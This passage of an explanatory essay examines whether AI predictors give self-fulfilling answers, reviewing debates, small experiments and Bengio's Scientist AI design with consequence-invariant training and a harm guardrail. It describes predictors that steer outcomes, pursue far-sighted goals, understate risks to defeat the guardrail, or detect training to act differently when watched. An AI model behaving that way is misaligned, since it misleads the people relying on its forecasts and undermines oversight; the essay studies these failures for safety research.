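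Hubinger was not persuaded. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor sets how much later rewards count, but only within an episode. Hubinger argued that a system that has learned to plan across steps might naturally keep planning past the end of an episode, especially in the real world, where the boundary is messy. Dai replied that an oracle giving a single answer has no steps to generalise from, and that developers of other systems could set the discount factor to zero. Still, Dai thought inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should look for a general solution instead of blocking each failure separately.

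The training method also matters. Another participant, Ofer, imagined a method that keeps a model after every success and replaces all its parameters with random ones after every failure. Suppose one kind of model fails 10% of the time, and a second kind fails only 1% of the time because its answers make later questions easier. On average, the first kind lasts 10 episodes and the second lasts 100. If random replacement produces both equally often, the second kind will be in place about 91% of the time, even though the method checks only the current episode.

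Ofer later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, though it may apply to evolutionary methods. Christiano suggested asking whether a given training method makes a policy with some worrying property more likely to appear. He said most methods in use are known to converge at least roughly to good performance within each episode. This convergence rules out a reward for far-sightedness, but it doesn't show that the resulting system has no far-sighted goals.

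### Self-fulfilling answers that the system never met in training

A capable predictor could work out that self-fulfilling answers exist without having seen one rewarded. It might learn from books that investors react to forecasts, and from its question that it is a forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson give an example of this, in which a system moves from 6 to 10.5 after realising that people will read its answer. Hudson lists such generalisation from historical data as one of four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without being deliberately trained to. Another is learning to search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score.

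A more extreme version of the claim has circulated in online discussions. Someone asks a superintelligent predictor to complete a text. The predictor considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over the world and filled it with completions designed to corrupt the predictor. Since those would then be the most common completions, the predictor outputs one, becomes corrupted and causes the takeover. One reader called this far-fetched and would gladly have traded worries about AI agents, which they found much more compelling, for worries like this one. The reader's doubt seems fair because, unlike in the profit forecast example, the predictor would have to find the takeover likely before anything had happened to suggest it.

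Rubi and Johannes argue that training may favour an honest forecaster because it is simpler than one that maximises its score. An honest forecaster just reports the probabilities it estimates. One that maximises its score has to estimate them too, then calculate what to report, and on historical data this extra step never improves the result. This argument counts against an answer of 12.5 but not 10.5, since a system that honestly reports what it expects after publication also answers 10.5.

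Reaching 10.5 requires the system to predict its own answer, which depends on its prediction of its own answer, and so on. The system can stop this regress by imagining that people will read a simpler forecaster's answer instead. If the simpler forecaster always says 6, the system predicts 7.8 and stops. The result is unique and close to the real world, but somebody has to choose the simpler forecaster, and a system that could influence that choice would regain some control.

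Rubi and Johannes think that a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one. They are more hopeful about systems that consider each question separately, which they think many training procedures may plausibly produce. Neither judgement is based on experiments.

### Which self-fulfilling answer should it give?

If several answers would each come true once published, more than one may tie for the best score. In Heitzig's example of the founder, publishing a 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 chance of success would make that figure correct. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09 respectively. The best score therefore goes equally to an answer that makes the startup very likely to fail and one that makes it very likely to succeed.

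Even when one forecast scores better than another, the reason has nothing to do with the people affected. Rubi and Johannes imagine a case where forecasting either 80% or 30% would make that the true probability. A system that maximises its expected score would report 80%, because its expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21. A system that honestly reports its beliefs could give either forecast, so it needs some other way to choose. Training on independent labels doesn't provide one, since each training question had only one correct answer.

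The choice may then depend on how the system searches. In Heitzig's example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. An oracle that starts there and repeatedly corrects its answer for the readers' reaction moves to 0.31 and eventually to 0.1. One that started at 0.85 would reach 0.9. The oracle can therefore settle on an answer that makes the startup likely to fail even if nobody wants it to fail.

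Self-fulfilling answers might tend to be acceptable to their readers. Rubi and Johannes reason that if a forecast says people will do something that turns out badly for them, those people won't do it, so the forecast won't come true. But they also see exceptions, such as when a trusted oracle predicts a market crash. Each investor would then be sensible to sell, even though their combined selling causes the crash.

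Heitzig's remedy, reporting a set, has a similar difficulty. The smallest set that meets Heitzig's conditions in this example includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A more even-handed version runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. Heitzig leaves open which is better. Bengio and colleagues would instead have a separate part of the system choose among self-fulfilling answers, using explicit criteria that people can audit. This makes the choice visible, but people still have to decide on the criteria.

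### If a hostile party might control the labels later

Dai's worry about an unfriendly government that takes over the labels also depends on what the system has learned to predict. A system trained on company accounts might learn to forecast profits, or whatever figure the accounts will show. These figures match as long as the accounts are accurate.

Suppose a system expects a company's profit to be 6. The label arrives in a year, and the system sees a 5% chance that a group of shareholders will have seized the records by then. The shareholders want high forecasts now, so they announce that they would record a profit of 106. A system that forecasts the actual profit still answers 6, but one that forecasts the recorded profit under squared error answers 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 106 = 11, which serves the shareholders at the expense of whoever asked. The shareholders don't need to read the answer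 to do this, so the label is still independent of it.

Dai mentions that the hostile party could also be an unaligned AI, and describes a stranger case in which the oracle believes it is in a simulation whose operators will change its labels. If all the labels are collected before training, nobody has a chance to seize them. But a system that has learned to predict "whatever the developers will record" may keep doing so after training ends, when there will be no real label.

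### Experiments on whether trained systems steer

The language models described earlier that learned to exploit users or write trivial tests were rewarded for influence during training, so those experiments don't show what a model does after training on independent labels. Plain gradient training passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, but those tests examined learning algorithms, not the goals of a finished model.

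Hudson's second experiment comes closer. It began with small networks that had already learned to steer a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions, then trained them further using several methods. One method treated the decision as fixed, much as training on historical data does. This reduced the steering, but more slowly and by less than making two differing predictions from the same network compete. Gradient descent on fixed outcomes can therefore weaken learned steering, which is consistent with Dai's argument. In a separate check, training the networks on historical data beforehand made no major difference to the results, so early training on independent labels gave no lasting protection once later training rewarded influence. These networks only predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions and could not reason about their own situation, so they are a poor guide to a system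 that can.

Testing a language model is harder. *testing for consequence blindness in llms using the hi ads*, an online proposal from one of the creators of the 2020 tests, considers giving pretrained language models the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. The main problem is how to tell the model its goal. If a prompt explains the goal, the result may depend on the wording. The model could instead be fine-tuned to count only the present reward, and the author would take a failure after such training as fairly strong evidence of a malign system. But a model could also cooperate because it is imitating people in its training text, or recognise the test because that text included the paper. One suggestion was to run the test in an invented language, where simple imitation would be less likely. The proposal reports no results.

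Around the time of ChatGPT's release, Murphy and a colleague ran an early experiment on steering in fine-tuned language models. They also outlined a follow-up in which a model chooses at random between options labelled A and B, one of which contains an offensive phrase. In some prompts, the model must later repeat the whole phrase. If it avoids the offensive option more in those prompts, it may be sacrificing accuracy on the current word to make later words easier.

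Readers discussing *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* disagreed about what such a result would mean. One pointed out that a model told to continue a conversation with an inoffensive assistant would avoid the phrase simply by predicting well. Another showed that GPT-3 looks ahead, since it preferred "a" to "an" when the next word was likely to be "tiger". Murphy replied that this is harmless because the model looks ahead only to predict the current word better. Steering would mean accepting a worse prediction now to improve later ones.

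These experiments don't show whether today's language models would choose a self-fulfilling forecast, or steer an outcome, after training only on independent labels. Bengio and colleagues raise the same question about their own design, and part of their answer is that dangerous predictors should be rare. A more direct test would be to tell a model how the investors react and ask it for a profit forecast, adding in half the trials that the forecast will stay sealed until the accounts are published. An answer of 6 when sealed and 10.5 when public would show that the model's forecast allows for its effect on readers. A public answer of 12.5 would be more worrying, since it makes sense only if the forecast is chosen for low error rather than a correct average.

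## Can an entire training process be kept blind to the consequences of its answers?

Label independence protects individual scores, but developers can undo that protection by choosing a checkpoint based on its results in live use. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to protect every step of training. Their design, the *Scientist AI*, comes from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in 2025. The core of the Scientist AI is the *Predictor*, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Under *consequence-invariant training*, nothing in the process that produces the Predictor depends on what happens when people read its answers.

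### Training on a fixed record

The developers first collect a dataset and freeze it. The Predictor then learns to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a *prior* (an initial weighting of possible explanations) on this dataset.

Suppose two explanations of a company's accounts start out equally likely. One gives a 20% chance of a loss next year and the other 60%, and the existing accounts are three times as probable under the first. The posterior then gives the explanations weights of 75% and 25%, so the target for "the company will make a loss" is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%. No computer could weigh every possible explanation, so the Predictor only approximates the posterior. But the prior and the frozen data determine the target, so publishing an answer cannot change it.

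Developers may penalise the Predictor for answering 50% instead of 30%, but not because publishing its answer led to a loss or because a simulation predicts that it would. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the parameter updates and the choice of checkpoint.

Before training, a step called *contextualization* separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else goes into the dataset as a record that someone said it, and the Predictor has to infer whether it was true. A user could then ask for a company's actual profit instead of the figure its accounts will show, which matters if shareholders might seize the accounts and falsify them.

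Contextualization should also stop the Predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that such a model would be hard to train without human text, and that training on human text would again produce an AI that can play a malicious character. The Predictor does have to model malicious people to predict what they say. The design therefore depends on the Predictor keeping what a person would say separate from what is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but have not yet given an algorithm for it.

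### A coin tossed after release

The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and to the relabelled question. A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the update between their relabelled versions.

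Suppose that after the Predictor's release, someone tosses a coin weighted to match the Predictor's published chance of heads, as long as that chance is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is then correct. A system scored on the toss would minimise its expected squared error by publishing 25% or 75%, which gives an error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But if nothing in the past favours heads, and the prior treats a forecast of 30% like one of 70%, then swapping heads and tails is a permitted relabelling. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give each side a probability of 50%.

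Training has to meet a weaker requirement. It may produce a predictor that answers 60%, but if it starts from an even mix of random networks, it must be equally likely to produce one that answers 40%.

In Bengio and colleagues' own example, repeated tosses move a marker left or right along a line. If a consequence-invariant predictor gives a 70% chance of a step right at position 3, it must give 30% at position −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5, because that would require favouring steps to the right at both positions. It could still steer the marker to 0 by favouring steps to the left at 3 and to the right at −3, which the definition allows.

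Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. Given past accounts, for example, profits of 6 and 10.5 are not equally likely, so no permitted relabelling simply swaps them. For profit forecasts, most of the protection therefore has to come from the practical rule about training signals. They argue that rewarding consequences would violate the formal definition, but leave the exact relationship between the rule and the definition to future work.

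### Forecasting the effects of a released answer

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. The design treats a released answer as an *intervention*, a value that someone sets from outside. If a good forecaster predicts a profit of 10, you might infer that the company was already doing well. But if someone sets the forecast to 10, you learn nothing about the company's past, and you only need to work out how readers will react.

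One system could therefore forecast a company's profit both if the forecast is published and if it isn't. It could also tell a doctor what a patient's risk would be if no warning were given, and tell a hospital manager what the risk would be after a warning.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training questions that ask how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. The training program never adjusts the Predictor based on the consequences of its released answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to arrange this. The Predictor first learns explanations, such as how much a forecast raises profits, from past records. Its forecasts about the future must then agree with those explanations, but a stop-gradient prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. They have not yet shown that this method satisfies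 the formal definition.

Getting the effects right is a separate problem, which Fornasiere and colleagues call open. Bengio and colleagues propose creating toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts and adding the results to the dataset. That would teach the Predictor that predictions can have effects, but little about how strongly investors react.

An objection in the online critique is that a system cannot learn what causes what from data alone, and has to act or make causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right about the causes they describe. Another reply was that such a system would only index existing knowledge.

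The objection is correct for some records. In an earlier example, three formulas fitted the same records but predicted profits from 7.8 to 13 for the same company. If the Predictor gave all three formulas equal probability, it would average their predictions and expect a profit of about 10.3. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it would have no drive to run an experiment to find out which formula was right. That makes it safer but leaves people to run the experiments. They could vary the published forecasts and add the results to a later dataset.

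### Who chooses among answers that come true?

The Predictor estimates what would follow each possible answer, and a separate program called the *Scaffold* decides which answer to release. The Scaffold looks for a fixed point, such as 10.5 for the company. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there are none, it can release the answer closest to its own predicted outcome.

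The least-miss criterion can have arbitrary effects. In the extreme school example, where no forecast comes true, a forecast of 0.5 misses by 0.5, the least of any forecast, and the student gets help and graduates. If the school helped only students whose forecast was below 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 would still have the smallest miss, but the student would get no help and drop out. The auditors should therefore also require the Scaffold to consider harm.

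Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of values. Heitzig avoids asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, since people who ask a question know that they will read the answer.

The reported set must contain every outcome that could result, including the outcome if the oracle declines to answer, and nothing else, except the values needed to fill the gaps if the answer has to be an interval. The oracle reports the smallest set that qualifies, which Heitzig proves always exists. If the set only had to contain the actual outcome, the oracle would still have to choose, because in the example of the founder's startup the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would both pass. Heitzig's other reason is that readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it.

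In the company example, a program can find this interval by starting from 6 and repeatedly querying the Predictor for the profit that would follow. The answers rise to 10.5 in the same steps as in yearly retraining, but the program computes them before anyone publishes a forecast. The oracle then reports "6 to 10.5". If investors act on the midpoint, 8.25, the profit is 9.15, which is inside the interval.

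The interval runs from the unforecast outcome to the fixed point under three conditions:

- The outcome changes continuously with the forecast.
- A higher forecast never lowers the outcome.
- Announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce.

Heitzig proves this for probabilities and extends the general method to other quantities, such as averages. If a higher forecast attracted competitors, the second condition would fail. For example, suppose the profit were 6 without a forecast and 16 − 0.6 × forecast with one. The fixed point would be 10, but the interval would run from 6 to 12.4, because a reader who acted on a forecast of 6 would cause a profit of 12.4.

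The table compares the two approaches. It assumes that the school gives no help if it has no forecast.

| Case | Answers that come true | Answer released by the Scaffold | Heitzig's smallest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with F = 6 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 6 to 10.5 |
| Founder's startup | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9, if the criterion is the lowest risk of failure | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| School with a cutoff | None | 0.5, if the criterion is the smallest miss | 0 to 1 |

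Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but it can still harm the person who asks. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react, announcing "0.1 to 0.4" lowers the founder's chance of success from 40% to about 22%. The even-handed version, "0.1 to 0.9", leaves it at about 41%, but somebody still has to choose between the two versions.

An audited preference for success seems better for the founder than a neutral rule that makes failure more likely, but Heitzig's rule is better for an election forecast, where any preference between outcomes would be partisan. Both approaches rely on the Predictor's estimates of how people would react to unreleased answers. Heitzig lists how to make these estimates as an open question, since we can only observe what happens after the answer that is released.

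### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Even without a reward for influence, training might produce a Predictor with a harmful aim, which is the inner alignment problem. The Scaffold therefore includes a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the risk too much. A Predictor could defeat this check by understating the risks.

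Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7. The test uses probabilities from the posterior, not from the Predictor.

They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss and define two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

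probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues prove that training cannot raise the dangerous share of any band above C_bad × R_shell, and therefore that the average over all bands cannot exceed it either. The proof assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and they argue, but do not prove, that both factors are small. Neither factor can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but a failed search would not confirm it.

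The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

But one network's mistakes are rarely independent. If one Predictor in 1,000 wrongly rates a certain style of message as harmless, that error could account for all 10,000 misjudgements, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be one in 1,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors have little effect on the loss. They have not shown that R_shell is small for any specific harm.

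The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. No training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an online post about predictors in general, suggests how that might happen. As one commenter paraphrased it, the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose actions for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Training for accuracy alone could then make C_bad large. Another commenter objected that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, without starting from a system that has goals. Bengio and colleagues would add that a goal-directed Predictor is dangerous only if it also understates harm in a coordinated way, which the training loss penalises. No experiment has yet measured how strong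 either effect is.

Bengio and colleagues list a further assumption of the safety argument, that the guardrail works over a whole series of answers. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, a risk of 1% would become 60%, even though each answer looked acceptable. They exclude misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between several Predictors from the argument. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

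### What later datasets bring back

Developers may add outcomes observed after release to the dataset for a later run, so one Predictor's influence can still reach the next. The extent of that influence depends on what the developers record. The enlarged dataset keeps the old records, including the company's profit of 6 from years without a forecast. If the new record reads "a profit of 7.8 after a published forecast of 6", the next Predictor can attribute the extra 1.8 to the forecast, which helps it estimate the effect of forecasts, and it can still answer 6 for a year without one. If the record reads only "a profit of 7.8", the increase looks like growth, and the next Predictor's estimate for a year without a forecast will be too high. Repeatedly leaving out the forecast could produce some of the same drift as yearly retraining, though the old records would slow it.

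Even complete records may not be enough if the market has also changed, because there are no recent years without a forecast for comparison. Randomly withholding some forecasts would solve this, but the design doesn't require it. The Scaffold withholds some answers, but only those whose release looks harmful, so they are not a random sample.

The previous Predictor can also influence which checkpoint developers choose. They may keep the one that best fits the enlarged dataset, which can favour a checkpoint that resembles the previous Predictor, as in the earlier example of models tested on their predecessor's web text.

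The theory treats the selection of facts to record as *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. This is doubtful once people act on the answers. If a bank rejects applicants on the Predictor's advice, the answers determine which loans exist. The accuracy results also assume that a growing dataset provides more and more information about how the world works, but more years of lending would add nothing about the people the bank rejects.

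Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately engineered datasets from their analysis. They believe it would be difficult to select data so that the posterior itself has a particular effect when deployed, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident. That is plausible for a dataset collected before any Predictor exists, but less so for later datasets, because a dangerous Predictor could influence what people collect.

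The bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor covers one training run. If the bound were one in a million for each of 100 runs, the probability of at least one dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. But the assumptions would have to hold in every run, and a single dangerous Predictor could corrupt the data for all later runs.

### Progress towards a prototype

LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Predictor. The page's one experimental paper tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model during which sentence this had happened. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

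Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training to improve what it learns, so a model that can detect this might be able to tell that it is being trained. It could then behave differently in training than in use, and random erasure is meant to prevent that difference. The experiment shows that models can detect the disturbance, but it does not show that they use it to change their behaviour.

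LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

The Predictor is supposed to start from random parameters, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. Comparing that model's safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models would give an earlier, partial test of the approach, although the model might keep habits of imitation from its original training.
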